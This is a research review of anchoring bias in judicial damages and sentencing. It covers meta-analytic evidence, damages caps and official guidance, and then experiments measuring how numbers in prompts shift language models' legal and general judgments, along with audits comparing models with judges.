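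Numbers that judges ought to ignore had similar effects. In a 2005 study, Wistrich and colleagues found effects of 0.58 and 0.86 when judges saw a figure in evidence that the law did not allow them to consider. In other experiments, the plaintiff mentioned an award from a television court show. Guthrie and colleagues found an effect of 0.69 in 2009, with 82 participants. The mention had much less effect on the larger group of judges in the 2015 paper, at 0.33 for a low figure and 0.14 for a high one, and the effect of the high figure could be due to chance.

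Rachlinski and colleagues, who tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries, argue that judges construct the right sum afresh each time from whatever is in front of them. This problem would be harder to fix with training and good rules than if judges had a stable sum in mind and sometimes misjudged it. Judges know that a worse injury deserves more money, so awards keep a sensible order, but their overall level is partly arbitrary. In the same paper, judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years, which is hard to explain if they had already settled on a length.

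### Caps can raise awards as well as lower them

Legislatures cap damages to hold down awards and make them more predictable. A cap reduces any award above it, so if a jury decides on $900,000 and the cap is $300,000, the plaintiff gets $300,000. It has no legal effect on smaller awards, but it puts a large number in the mind of anyone who knows about it.

Rachlinski and colleagues asked Canadian trial judges to set damages for pain and suffering in an invented injury case, and reminded half of them that Canada has a cap of about $300,000. According to LexBlog, judges who got the reminder awarded about $100,000 on average, compared with $50,000 for the others. The difference is about a fifth of the gap between $50,000 and the cap. Canadian trial judges could be expected to know the cap already, so the reminder should have given them little new information, though a judge might sensibly treat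 the cap as the right sum for the worst possible injury and award less for other injuries. The paper's US judges reacted at least as strongly to a cap, with an effect of 0.95 against 0.46 in Canada, although there were only 58 of them.

The effect on the total that defendants pay depends on the mix of cases. Suppose that a cap of $300,000 closes a fifth of the gap for every award below it:

| Award without a cap | Award when the judge or jury knows of the cap |
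|---|---|
| $50,000 | $100,000 |
| $200,000 | $220,000 |
| $900,000 | $300,000 |

The cap saves defendants $600,000 on each $900,000 case but costs them an extra $50,000 on each $50,000 case. Overall, defendants save money with five small cases for every large one, break even with twelve, and pay more with twenty. In every mix, people with the worst injuries receive less and people with minor injuries receive more.

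In experiments with mock jurors, caps acted as anchors, but the size of the effect varied. For the simulated civil trial in Hinsz and Indahl (1995), the meta-analysis records effects between 0.60 and 1.33 when groups that saw a number were compared with a group that saw none, but only 0.39 when a high number was compared with a low one. Robbennolt and Studebaker (1999) studied caps on punitive damages and found an effect of 1.29 in an experiment with 124 people and 0.53 in a second one with 349. The smaller effect in the larger experiment is what one would expect if the first result was partly luck.

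Evidence from real payments seems to contradict the experiments. Hans and colleagues report that caps reduce the amounts defendants pay and harm the most seriously injured plaintiffs most. Both findings can be right, because a few very large awards may account for much of the money and a cap can only anchor jurors who know about it. If the judge applies the cap after the verdict without having told the jury, it reduces the large awards without changing the small ones. This isn't possible when a judge sets the award, because the judge has to know the law.

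It is also uncertain whether caps make awards more predictable. Hans and colleagues note that a cap influences only some of the jurors who know about it, so a cap that has little to do with the case may make awards vary more. Bystranowski and colleagues tested the more general idea that people anchor less when their answers have an upper limit. Anchors had a larger effect on limited scales in one group of experiments and a smaller effect in the other, so a ceiling doesn't seem to protect a judge or jury from the influence of other numbers.

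### The pooled evidence

The meta-analysis covers 29 studies with 93 effects and 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 were legal professionals or law students. The average d was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73) in experiments that compared an anchor with no anchor, and 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12) in those that compared a high anchor with a low one. The effect should be larger in high-versus-low comparisons because the anchors pull the two groups in different directions. People in a group without an anchor may also think up their own numbers, which spreads out their answers and makes any effect look smaller.

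Both averages are probably too high. Smaller experiments tended to produce larger effects, a typical sign of publication bias. Bystranowski and colleagues used a method that estimates missing results, and it added 14 to each group of experiments. Anchoring still had an effect after this correction, but the averages fell to 0.40 and 0.62, about two-thirds of their original size. The researchers warn that such corrections work badly when studies differ as much as these do, so the corrected figures are also rough.

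The type of number made some difference:

| Type of number | Average effect compared with no number | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Damages cap | 0.99 | 5 |
| Plaintiff's claim | 0.82 | 18 |
| Prosecutor's demand | 0.51 | 9 |
| Defendant's counter-offer | 0.24 | 4 |
| Other numbers | 0.43 | 20 |

Only the plaintiff's claim has a statistically reliable advantage over the other anchors. The confidence interval for caps runs from 0.11 to 1.87, which is too wide to conclude that caps are the strongest anchors.

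Most of the other comparisons were inconclusive. Professionals anchored a little less than lay people in both groups of experiments (0.49 against 0.64, and 0.84 against 0.94), and effects were a little smaller in criminal cases than in civil ones, but chance could explain all of these gaps. First asking participants to compare the case with the anchor made no difference in experiments with a group that saw no number. It may have mattered in experiments comparing high and low anchors, though that gap could also be chance. Video and audio trials produced effects at least as large as written files, which is some evidence that anchoring is not an artefact of short written summaries.

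In the meta-analysis, a number's relevance made surprisingly little difference to its effect. The average effect was 0.52 for numbers unrelated to the case, 0.57 for figures from the parties, and 0.59 for informative numbers, such as awards in similar cases. If people responded to numbers mainly because of the information in them, these averages should be much further apart. The studies differ in many other ways, so relevance may still matter, as Glöckner and Englich found when they tested it directly. But the results give courts little reason to hope that judges and jurors will discount a number just because it is irrelevant.

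### When official guidance is the anchor

Gao (2026) argues in *The debiasing paradox* that legal guidance can anchor a judge even when it contains no figure. Gao compared Chinese and American rulings on deals that adjust a company's price after the sale. In the Chinese version, investors buy a stake on the condition that they can sell their shares back if the company misses its targets. Chinese courts disagreed about whether such clauses were valid, so in November 2019 the Supreme People's Court issued the Ninth Meeting Minutes, which set out three steps for judges to follow.

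Gao calls the Minutes a "normative anchor", meaning a prescribed line of reasoning that judges start from and fail to adjust to the facts. Two coders marked a published ruling as anchored if it cited the relevant article, did not systematically compare the facts with the article's conditions, and considered no other legal approach. Of 128 rulings on buy-back clauses issued after the Minutes, 61 (47.7%) met all three criteria. Of 42 rulings on private loans, where the Minutes also apply but the law is more settled, 11 (26.2%) did. Gao infers that judges rely more on official guidance when the law is unclear.

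The comparison with American rulings is weaker than it sounds. US courts have no equivalent of the Minutes, so the coders could not measure anchoring in the 63 American rulings. They could only compare other biases, such as treating a clause as a disguised loan without considering other descriptions of it. This bias appeared in 42.2% of the Chinese rulings and 27.0% of the American ones. But the reasoning averaged 847 characters in the Chinese rulings and 2,341 words in the American ones, and a longer opinion has more room to mention alternatives.

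A short opinion doesn't prove that the judge thought narrowly. Gao admits this and calls the evidence preliminary. The study also stretches the idea of an anchor beyond numbers, and it doesn't measure how far any sum moved. Gao cites the meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues for the claim that relevant anchors reliably have larger effects, but it found only limited evidence of that. The study does give a reason to look at how judges use guidance as well as whether they follow it. Judge Bennett made a similar complaint about the US sentencing guidelines.

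### How the law limits numbers

Most US courts let a lawyer name a sum for pain and suffering to the jury, but some forbid it. A ban removes the strongest anchor in the meta-analysis, along with any information in the claim. Jurors still need a figure, and on Hans and Reyna's account they will take one from the medical bills, the lost wages or their own lives. These numbers may measure pain no better than the claim does. Jurors' figures might also vary more than if they had all heard the same claim.

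After the verdict, a judge who finds the award excessive or inadequate can order a new trial unless the parties accept a different sum. In New York, judges look at comparable cases to decide whether the award "deviates materially from what would be reasonable compensation". Hans and colleagues point out that it's unclear how judges choose those cases. Another weakness is that the judge starts from the jury's figure. Researchers produce anchoring in the laboratory with the same sort of question, such as whether $4 million is too much.

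The law deliberately anchors punitive damages to compensation. Greene notes that appeal courts expect a reasonable relationship between the two. This constrains punitive awards, but an inflated award for pain can then justify an inflated punitive award.

In *Gregory v. Chohan*, where counsel mentioned a fighter jet and a Rothko painting, the Texas Supreme Court overturned the award and ordered a new trial. The lead opinion required a rational connection between the evidence and the amount. This rule targets unsupported figures, which is better than targeting large ones because some injuries deserve very large awards. It is harder to say what evidence would connect a family's grief to $5 million rather than $2 million. Lawyers who may not compare a life to a painting can still look for a number that sounds more reasonable.

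Some scholars propose giving judges and jurors good numbers instead of trying to keep bad ones from them. Bystranowski and colleagues suggest telling them the average award in similar cases. In experiments by Saks and colleagues (1997) and by Bavli and Mozer (2019), such information made mock jurors' awards less variable. A fixed schedule of sums for each injury, like those used for workplace accidents, would go further, but it could lead to similar awards for people whose lives the same injury has affected very differently. Both proposals are based on the assumption that people will anchor on something, and both, like a sentencing guideline, would spread any error to every case.

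A judge can also tell the jury to disregard a figure that a lawyer should not have mentioned. Results from Wistrich and colleagues suggest this will often fail, since even judges moved towards numbers they knew they could not use. Bystranowski and colleagues raise the possibility that excluding a number makes it more noticeable, so telling jurors to forget $71 million could strengthen its effect.

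## How numbers in a prompt shift a language model's answer

Judges remember a case, so a researcher can show each judge only one version of it. A language model keeps nothing between conversations unless the software around it stores the text, so a researcher can ask it the same question hundreds of times and change only the number. This makes anchoring much easier to measure in models than in people, but results for one model may not hold for another. Many of the best-known findings come from models released in 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o, and are now mostly of historical interest.

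### Measuring the shift

The basic test uses two prompts that are identical except for one number. A model's answers vary from run to run, so researchers collect many answers to each prompt, check whether the two sets differ by more than chance would produce, and calculate the anchoring index from the medians.

Some models also let researchers read the probabilities behind an answer, which makes sampling unnecessary. Suppose a model has to choose a sentence of 24, 30 or 36 months, and the two prompts differ only in the prosecutor's demand:

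| Possible answer | Probability after a demand for 24 months | Probability after a demand for 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 60% | 25% |
| 30 months | 30% | 35% |
| 36 months | 10% | 40% |

Multiplying each answer by its probability gives an average of 27.0 months after the low demand and 30.9 after the high one. The index is 3.9 ÷ 12, or about 0.33. The median answer rises from 24 to 30 months, an index of 0.5. If the software always picks the most probable answer, the output rises from 24 to 36 months, an index of 1. All three figures correctly describe the same model, so a published index is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers calculated it. A judge who asks once sees a single answer, which the demand may shift by much more or much less than it shifts the average.

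If only one of the two prompts being compared contains the sentence with the number, the rest of that sentence could also change the answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) therefore keeps the sentence in both prompts and, in one of them, replaces the number with a row of Xs that takes up as many tokens.

A model might also follow a number because it looks like evidence. To separate the two explanations, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) presented each number once as the output of a random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable source. According to Jhang, AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, similarly distinguishes plausible from irrelevant anchors.

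### Tests on general questions

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 questions from a forecasting game that people had already played. Each prompt included a background fact, such as the previous Sunday's temperature (68°F) for a question about the weather in Ottawa. For that question, some prompts added a prediction of 60°F from "Tom", and others added a prediction of 76°F from "Sally". The models answered each version 30 times. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for the people who had played the game.

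Predictions from named forecasters had the strongest effect. All three models moved in the expected direction on all 12 of these questions, and on some, changing the prediction moved GPT-4's and GPT-4o's answers by the full gap between the two predictions. As with a prosecutor's demand, following the prediction isn't clearly a mistake, since a forecaster may know something relevant.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger test, SynAnchors, with 100 questions. In 60 of them, the model must first say whether the answer is higher or lower than some number, as in the classic experiments. The other 40 place an irrelevant number before the question, such as the number of socks in a drawer before a question about trees in the Amazon. The researchers gave each version to 11 models, usually 100 times. They counted a question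 of the first kind as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. They counted a question of the second kind as anchored if the answers changed by more than 20% on average.

The share of anchored questions ranged from 22% to 61%. For GPT-4o it was 37% when the model first had to compare the number with what it was judging, and 13% when the number was irrelevant. The two kinds of question have different cut-offs, so GPT-4o's two shares aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern resembles the finding that people anchor less when they don't make that comparison. A user who asks a model whether a 60-month sentence is too high is asking it to make the comparison.

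Huang and colleagues also report an average index for each model, between 0.28 and 0.62, and compare it with a human range of 0.4 to 0.6. These averages are less trustworthy than the counts. Before averaging, the researchers dropped the minus signs from cases where the answers moved away from the anchor, so even random variation pushes the average above zero.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, calculated how likely each of six small open models was to give each whole percentage from 0% to 100% as its answer, instead of sampling answers. The questions included what share of United Nations members are Asian countries. After anchors of 10 and 65, the median difference between the average answers was 7.17 percentage points, an index of about 0.13. The difference among people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment was 20 points. Valencia-Clavijo treats that comparison only as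 background, because the human figure comes from one question and the model figure from five. The study excluded Tversky and Kahneman's original question, about African countries, from its totals because the models' training text may have included the famous experiment.

### When the number is an earlier verdict

Models now often grade text written by other models, and the grader's prompt may include the score from an earlier round. A court would create a similar situation if a clerk asked a model to review a draft judgment that already contained a figure. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such a score in 192,000 attempted evaluations.

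Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was the pass mark. Some prompts contained only the text and the grading criteria. Others also described the text as a revision, and a third group added the attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers presented this score as genuine but had drawn it at random from below the pass mark, so it was unrelated to the text.

Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when the prompt included the earlier score. On average, ratings fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude 4.5 Sonnet also passed the texts 22 percentage points less often, so even a drop of less than one point could easily change what happens to a piece of work.

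It is less clear that this is anchoring in the strict sense, where an earlier score of 1.0 should pull ratings down further than a score of 3.9. In a closer look at GPT-4.1, the size of the earlier score made almost no difference to its ratings of one piece of creative writing. Any failing score cut the probability of a rating of 5 from 93% to almost zero, and nearly all of that probability moved to 4. On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's rating rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. The models may have been responding partly to the number and partly to being told that the text had failed before. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the third prompt added more than the number and no text had a high earlier score.

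Kapetanovic and colleagues found a related effect with labels instead of numbers. They used 441 commercial messages that people had sorted into permitted and problematic types. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it worked from scratch and 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. On the messages that the older model had classified correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the researchers supplied a false label. A second model that sees the first one's answer is therefore a weak check on it.

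### Whether stronger models resist better

In SynAnchors, the two smallest models were anchored on 57% and 61% of questions, and GPT-4o on 27%. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which were trained to reason at length before answering, were anchored on 25% and 22%. Jhang cites a study of simulated price negotiations by Takenami and colleagues that also found less anchoring in reasoning models.

Other results suggest that more capable models do not always anchor less. Lou and Sun concluded that stronger GPT models were more consistently biased. In the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues, the answers of three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numerical values set in training) shifted by 0.25, 0.01 and 0.03 points, so the shift did not steadily rise or fall with size. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is much more capable than any of them, shifted the most. DeepSeek-R1 shifted by 0.27 points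 despite its reasoning.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as stronger anchoring. Lou and Sun call GPT-3.5's anchoring weaker because its answers varied a lot between runs and so sometimes moved away from the hint by chance. But when its answers did move towards a hint, they often moved further. On one question with hints 51 units apart, GPT-4's answers differed by 0.6, GPT-4o's by 3.9 and GPT-3.5's by 23.7. A more capable model can therefore respond to anchors more reliably but by a smaller amount.

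Stronger models may also be less anchored because they can already answer more of the questions. Huang and colleagues tried to choose questions that models would not have met in training, but Jhang, who reused some of them in late 2026, found that several newer models already gave the right answers. Jhang therefore dropped the planned formal anchoring tests for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and for two settings of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 both had small average anchoring indices when the anchor was a random number. If that is because they had learned the facts, it is weak evidence about sentencing, since no fact in the training text settles how many months a particular defendant deserves. The older result may also be affected, because DeepSeek-R1, one of the least anchored models in SynAnchors, had generated the candidate questions.

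A model's confidence seems to affect anchoring separately from its knowledge. Confidence here means how strongly the model's probabilities favour one answer. Owusu and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman, from the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which found that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. A model that strongly favours 24 months may therefore be hard to move with a demand for 60, whether or not 24 months is the better sentence.

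That study also found that anchoring depends on post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions. In the newer paper by Owusu and colleagues, the post-trained version of a Qwen model moved further towards both low and high anchors than the version without post-training. For a Llama model, post-training strengthened the effect of low anchors and weakened that of high ones. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to anchoring, since two models of the same size can differ because of their post-training.

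The results on reasoning are also hard to compare because some experiments use models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1, while others tell an ordinary model to think step by step. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the anchor did not shift its answer. They suggest that other considerations dilute the anchor's effect. The link could also arise because the model has less use for the anchor on easier questions.

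The evidence so far suggests that an irrelevant number does little to change a recent model's answer when the question has a known answer. The evidence is much weaker that models resist a plausible number when the question has no right answer, which is the usual situation in court.

### Inside the network

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, about 30 in the models that researchers have studied most closely. Each layer passes its intermediate results to the next. Researchers can find where the anchor has its effect by copying some of these results from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes.

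Huang and colleagues used ten questions to trace where a number in the prompt affects Llama 3.1 8B's answer. They ran each prompt normally, ran it again with the important words scrambled, and then restored the intermediate results from the normal run in one place at a time. The number itself and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mostly in the early layers. They call the effect shallow and think later reasoning could therefore dilute it.

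Owusu and colleagues tested four models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 general-knowledge questions. They made each question multiple choice, with nine options that included the right answer and the anchor, and put a sentence about a slot machine before it. They then measured how much the slot machine's number narrowed the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the anchor.

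Next they ranked the connections between the network's components by how much each seemed to contribute to this change. To test the ranking, they gave the top connections their values from the run without the anchor and everything else its values from the run with the anchor. If the score returned to its unanchored level, those connections carried the effect. On a scale where 1 would mean full recovery from very few connections, the best method scored between 0.92 and 0.97. Ranking whole components instead of connections gave at most 0.71. The anchor's influence therefore seems to depend on particular connections between components, rather than on a single biased part that could be removed.

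Low and high anchors largely worked through the same connections inside a model. About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and a set found with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. The connections differed more between models. They were mostly in the earlier layers of the Llama models, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. Post-training also changed which connections mattered. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, its own top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the effect, while the top 5% from the instruction-following version recovered only 29%. A repair for anchoring that works on one version of a model might therefore need redoing after every round of training.

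This evidence covers only small models from 2024, one dataset and multiple-choice answers. The anchor was always a plainly irrelevant number, so the work doesn't show whether a prosecutor's demand, which a model might use as evidence, affects the answer through the same mechanisms. Owusu and colleagues did not test a fix.

Valencia-Clavijo measured the anchor's influence without looking inside the network, by splitting each prompt into four parts, trying all 16 combinations, and calculating how much the anchor contributed to the probabilities of the answers. In one model, the answers usually rose with the higher anchor while the anchor's measured contribution fell. Software that highlights influential passages in a prompt could therefore miss anchoring, at least if it works in a similar way.

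### Telling the model to ignore the number

Lou and Sun tried the simplest remedy, telling GPT-4 and GPT-4o to ignore the forecaster's prediction, but the answers still followed it. On one question with predictions eight units apart, both models gave answers exactly eight units apart despite the instruction, a slightly larger gap than without it. Asking the models to reason step by step, state general principles first, or reflect on and correct their answers brought no clear improvement either.

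Kapetanovic and colleagues got mixed results when they warned GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers. In the test on one summary, ratings no longer rose and fell with the size of the earlier score, but its presence still lowered them by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Telling the model to analyse each criterion separately increased the drop to 0.63 points. In the message-sorting task, though, a false label no longer reduced average accuracy when the model had been warned. The warning may work better when the model chooses between labels than when it picks a point on a scale, but one summary and one set of messages are too little evidence to establish that.

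Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving the earlier score out of the prompt if it is irrelevant. A blind prompt would also leave out the parties' figures, but the model would then lose any information they carry about the case.

### Making the model think again

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models. The table gives the share of questions on which each model was anchored:

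| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Request to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Extra background fact | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Second turn asking for a more accurate answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Further training on unanchored answers | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Setting independent criteria before answering again | 24.7% | 40.8% |

The last remedy was to ask the model how it would judge the question if nobody had given it a number. This reduced Llama's anchoring a good deal. For Qwen, it reduced anchoring from 43% to 35% on questions that began with a comparison, but increased it from 35% to 50% for irrelevant numbers.

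The extra fact did the most harm, perhaps because it can add another number to the prompt. For example, a question about plastic waste came after a statement that Britain has about 27.8 million households. A court could have the same problem if it gave a model more figures for context.

The second turn also increased anchoring in both models, although the researchers' request was neutral and suggested no new figure. The first answer remains in the conversation, so the model may start from it when it answers again. A judge who questions a model's figure and gets a similar one back shouldn't take the second figure as confirmation of the first.

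### Showing figures from both sides

Lou and Sun's most successful remedy was to give GPT-4 both forecasters' predictions. On eight of the 12 questions, the two predictions lay on either side of the answer GPT-4 gave without them, and with both predictions it gave nearly the same answer, such as 68.5 instead of 68. On the other four, its answers stayed far from the original ones, such as 10 instead of 6.

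This fits a model that picks a number midway between the predictions, and it doesn't show that the model weighed them. The original answer is also a doubtful standard, because that prompt already contained the background fact. Across GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in 72% of the tests that used only a relevant fact, the model gave the same or nearly the same answer on all 30 runs, and it may often have repeated the fact.

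Showing a model both sides' demands can cancel out errors only if the two sides exaggerate by similar amounts. A plaintiff can ask for any sum, but a defendant can't go below zero. If both figures are too high, as they may be when a defence lawyer has already moved towards a severe prosecutor's demand, showing both doesn't remove the error.

### Asking for several estimates

People sometimes estimate more accurately if they make more than one estimate and average them. Jhang asked models for five estimates in one answer, with a weight for each, and compared the weighted average with a single direct answer. Each anchor was the question's true answer multiplied or divided by 1.5. Jhang used a version of the anchoring index based on ratios, which suits quantities of very different sizes.

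The remedy, which required the model to produce five estimates, had opposite effects on two models when the anchors were random numbers. The index for Qwen3-8B, a small model, fell from 0.95 to 0.34. Before the remedy, it had come close to copying the anchor, since a number 2.25 times as large led to answers about 2.15 times as large. The index for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that had barely responded to the anchor before the remedy, rose from 0.04 to 0.20. These comparisons are descriptive because Jhang's formal tests did not cover the change in either model.

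Changing the answer scale didn't solve the problem either. In a separate experiment, Jhang asked four models to answer probability problems on a scale of 0 to 100 or on a shorter one. On the 0 to 100 scale, 40 of 128 answers included a percentage taken from the question. On a scale of 0 to 13, only one did, but the average error grew by about seven percentage points. A court that asked for a sentence in years to avoid echoing a demand in months could likewise get less visible copying but a worse answer.

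The five estimates in Jhang's main experiment are not independent, because the model writes them one after another and each can depend on those before it. Running the same prompt in five separate conversations would make them independent, but every prompt would still contain the anchor. If the anchor shifts each estimate six months towards the prosecutor's demand, it shifts the average by six months too, and the average will look more reliable because it varies less than a single estimate.

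## Audits of language models on sentencing and damages

Most tests of anchoring in models use questions with known answers, which a criminal sentence or an award for pain doesn't have. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test on a legal decision, a replay of the German dice experiment run in autumn 2026 on Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe. Jev reads a description of a situation and, instead of writing text, returns a choice or a score from a fixed set of options, with a probability for each, so that other software can act on the result directly.

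### The dice experiment on a model

Every prompt described the same shoplifting case and opened with an irrelevant line giving the sum of two dice. Jev then rated the right sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months. The researchers tried each sum from 2 to 12 five hundred times and averaged the possible sentences, weighted by their probabilities. The average was 6.248 months after a sum of 3 and 6.550 months after a sum of 9, a gap of 0.302 months, or about nine days. Among the junior lawyers who rolled a 3 or a 9 in the original experiment, the gap was 2.53 months, or about eleven weeks.

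The two anchors were six months apart in both experiments, so Jev's anchoring index is 0.302 ÷ 6, or about 0.05, against 0.42 for the lawyers. By this measure the lawyers anchored about eight times as strongly, but they could write down any sentence, while Jev's scale ran only from 3 to 9 months. A lawyer who chose twelve months after rolling a 9 raised the group's average by more than any answer from Jev could. The scale also implies that a sensible sentence is around six months, and Jev's average stayed between 6.2 and 6.9 months whatever the dice showed.

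Jev also did not clearly favor any of the options. Its confidence, which measures how tightly the probabilities cluster around one answer, averaged at most 17.6% for any sum and fell to 0.8% after a sum of 12. When probabilities are spread almost evenly over seven options, the average score falls near the middle of the scale. TypeSafe warns that such scores are not well calibrated for finding exact values between the levels.

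The procedure also differed, because Jev only read a sentence about dice, whereas the lawyers had to treat their number as a demand and compare it with the case. The missing comparison may explain part of the gap between 0.42 and 0.05. The index of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence of how a real demand for nine months would affect Jev's answer.

The experiment shows that an irrelevant number can shift the sentence a model gives, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap, 0.287 to 0.318 months, excludes zero. The interval is narrow because the researchers asked about one case many times. It shows how precisely they measured the effect of this prompt, and another case could give a different result. Within this case, the average sentence fell as the dice sum rose from 2 to 4 and generally rose from 5 onwards.

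Tests that copy famous experiments may also be unreliable, because a model may have encountered the originals in training. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a well-known probability puzzle, which it solved in all 500 attempts, and a rewritten version with the same logic, which it got wrong in all 500. They rewrote most of their tasks this way but not the dice test, so Jev's answers to that test might partly reflect descriptions of the German study, if its training included them.

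Other comparisons between people and models have similar problems:

| Task | Index for people | Index for models | How well the tests match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting sentence after a dice roll | 0.42 | 0.05 (Jev) | Different procedure, case text and answer format |
| Questions from a forecasting game | 0.61 | 0.45 (GPT-4) | Same set of questions |
| Shares of United Nations members | 0.36 | 0.13 (six small open models) | One question for people, five for models |

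The models moved less than the people in every row, but only the forecasting game is close to a matched test, and GPT-4 is several generations old. A study showing whether people or models anchor more would need judges and models to answer the same question about the same file in the same format.

### Comparing models with judges

Researchers at the University of Haifa have directly compared language models with judges, though not on anchoring. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), they gave two invented cases involving rape and violence to 123 retired judges and to GPT, Gemini and Claude models. Some prompts contained only the task, some added worked examples, and some asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. The researchers suggest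 that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

Lower spread would be an advantage in court, since two people who had done the same thing would receive similar sentences. But part of the judges' spread comes from disagreement between 123 people about how severely to punish. A model that answers the same file many times is more like one judge answering repeatedly, who would presumably also vary less than the whole group. Spread also doesn't measure whether sentences are too high or too low, since adding a year to every sentence would leave it unchanged.

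Closeness to the average is an even weaker test. Suppose five judges choose 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 months. Their average is 36 months, and their sentences differ from it by 14.4 months on average. A model that always answers 48 is only 12 months away, so it beats the judges on this test while giving everyone a year more than the average judge would. Any constant answer that isn't too far from the average will do well, because the judges disagree so much that many of them are far from it.

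The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, and treat the judges' average as a minimal benchmark. Anchoring can also distort this average. If all the judges read the same high demand, their average would rise, and a model that followed the demand to the same extent would look accurate.

*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study by Haifa researchers, compared models' sentences with ones that courts had imposed. The two were strongly correlated and similar in severity, and different models largely agreed with each other. Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph had posted the data in October 2024 as *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv*, so the models are at least two years old. The file is only 4.4 kilobytes, which suggests a small set of cases. Prosecutors' demands may also have influenced the real sentences, so a model could match them by reproducing that influence.

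Agreement was lower in parole cases. In *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini agreed with human decisions in 56% to 68% of 150 Israeli cases and leaned towards rehabilitation. If each decision was to grant or refuse parole, a coin toss would have agreed about half the time.

### Predicting damages

The largest test on damages uses awards from the European Court of Human Rights. When the Court finds that a state has violated someone's rights, it can award money for suffering and humiliation, setting the sum on an "equitable basis" with no published formula. Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, collected 14,575 of these decisions. They trained their methods on the older ones and tested them on the 2,897 most recent, from December 2021 to March 2026.

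A program that ignored the case and always answered with the median of the older awards was wrong by €11,006 on average. The best method, CatBoost, is a conventional statistical program that combines many small decision trees. Its average error was €9,881, only about 10% less. The best language model working from a prompt was the small Qwen3.5-9B, with an average error of about €10,800. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 did no better. The average award in the test cases was about €11,700, so the average errors were nearly as large as the average award, although a few very large awards account for much of both averages.

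Some prompts included up to five similar earlier cases, with the sums awarded and the Court's reasons. Even with this help, the models did worse than the methods trained on the older cases. For 699 judgments that met a legal expert's criteria for especially difficult cases, CatBoost's average error was about twice its average error on the whole test set.

Pu and colleagues deliberately withheld the applicants' claims and the governments' replies from the models, so their results can't show anchoring. The results do show how little a model can infer about the sum from the facts of a case alone. A claim could have a strong effect here, because the model has few other grounds for a particular figure.

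Researchers could test this with the same data by putting the claims, which the judgments contain, back into the prompts. If the models' errors shrank, the claims would be supplying useful information. Researchers could then double or halve the claims and see how much the models' answers moved with them. They would need to interpret the results cautiously, because the judgments are public and a model may have been trained on the older ones. The Court also writes the statement of facts in the same judgment that makes the award, so the facts may already be tilted towards the result.

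### Rules, sympathy and prestige

Models do better when a legal question has a rule to follow. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions of the case varied in whether the precedent supported or opposed the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. The judges gave the precedent less weight and were more lenient with the sympathetic defendant.

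In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a dispute about a car accident that 61 federal judges had already considered. A court had valued the injured passenger's non-economic damages at $750,000, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska had no cap, so the choice changed the award by $500,000. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro picked the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

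Posner and Saran do not assume that the model is the better judge, since some of the judges may have used their discretion to reach a result they thought fairer. The experiment is limited as a test of anchoring because nobody had to choose a sum. The damages were already fixed, and the cap mattered only if Kansas law was chosen. A model that applies a cap correctly could still treat the cap as a hint when it has to value an injury itself.

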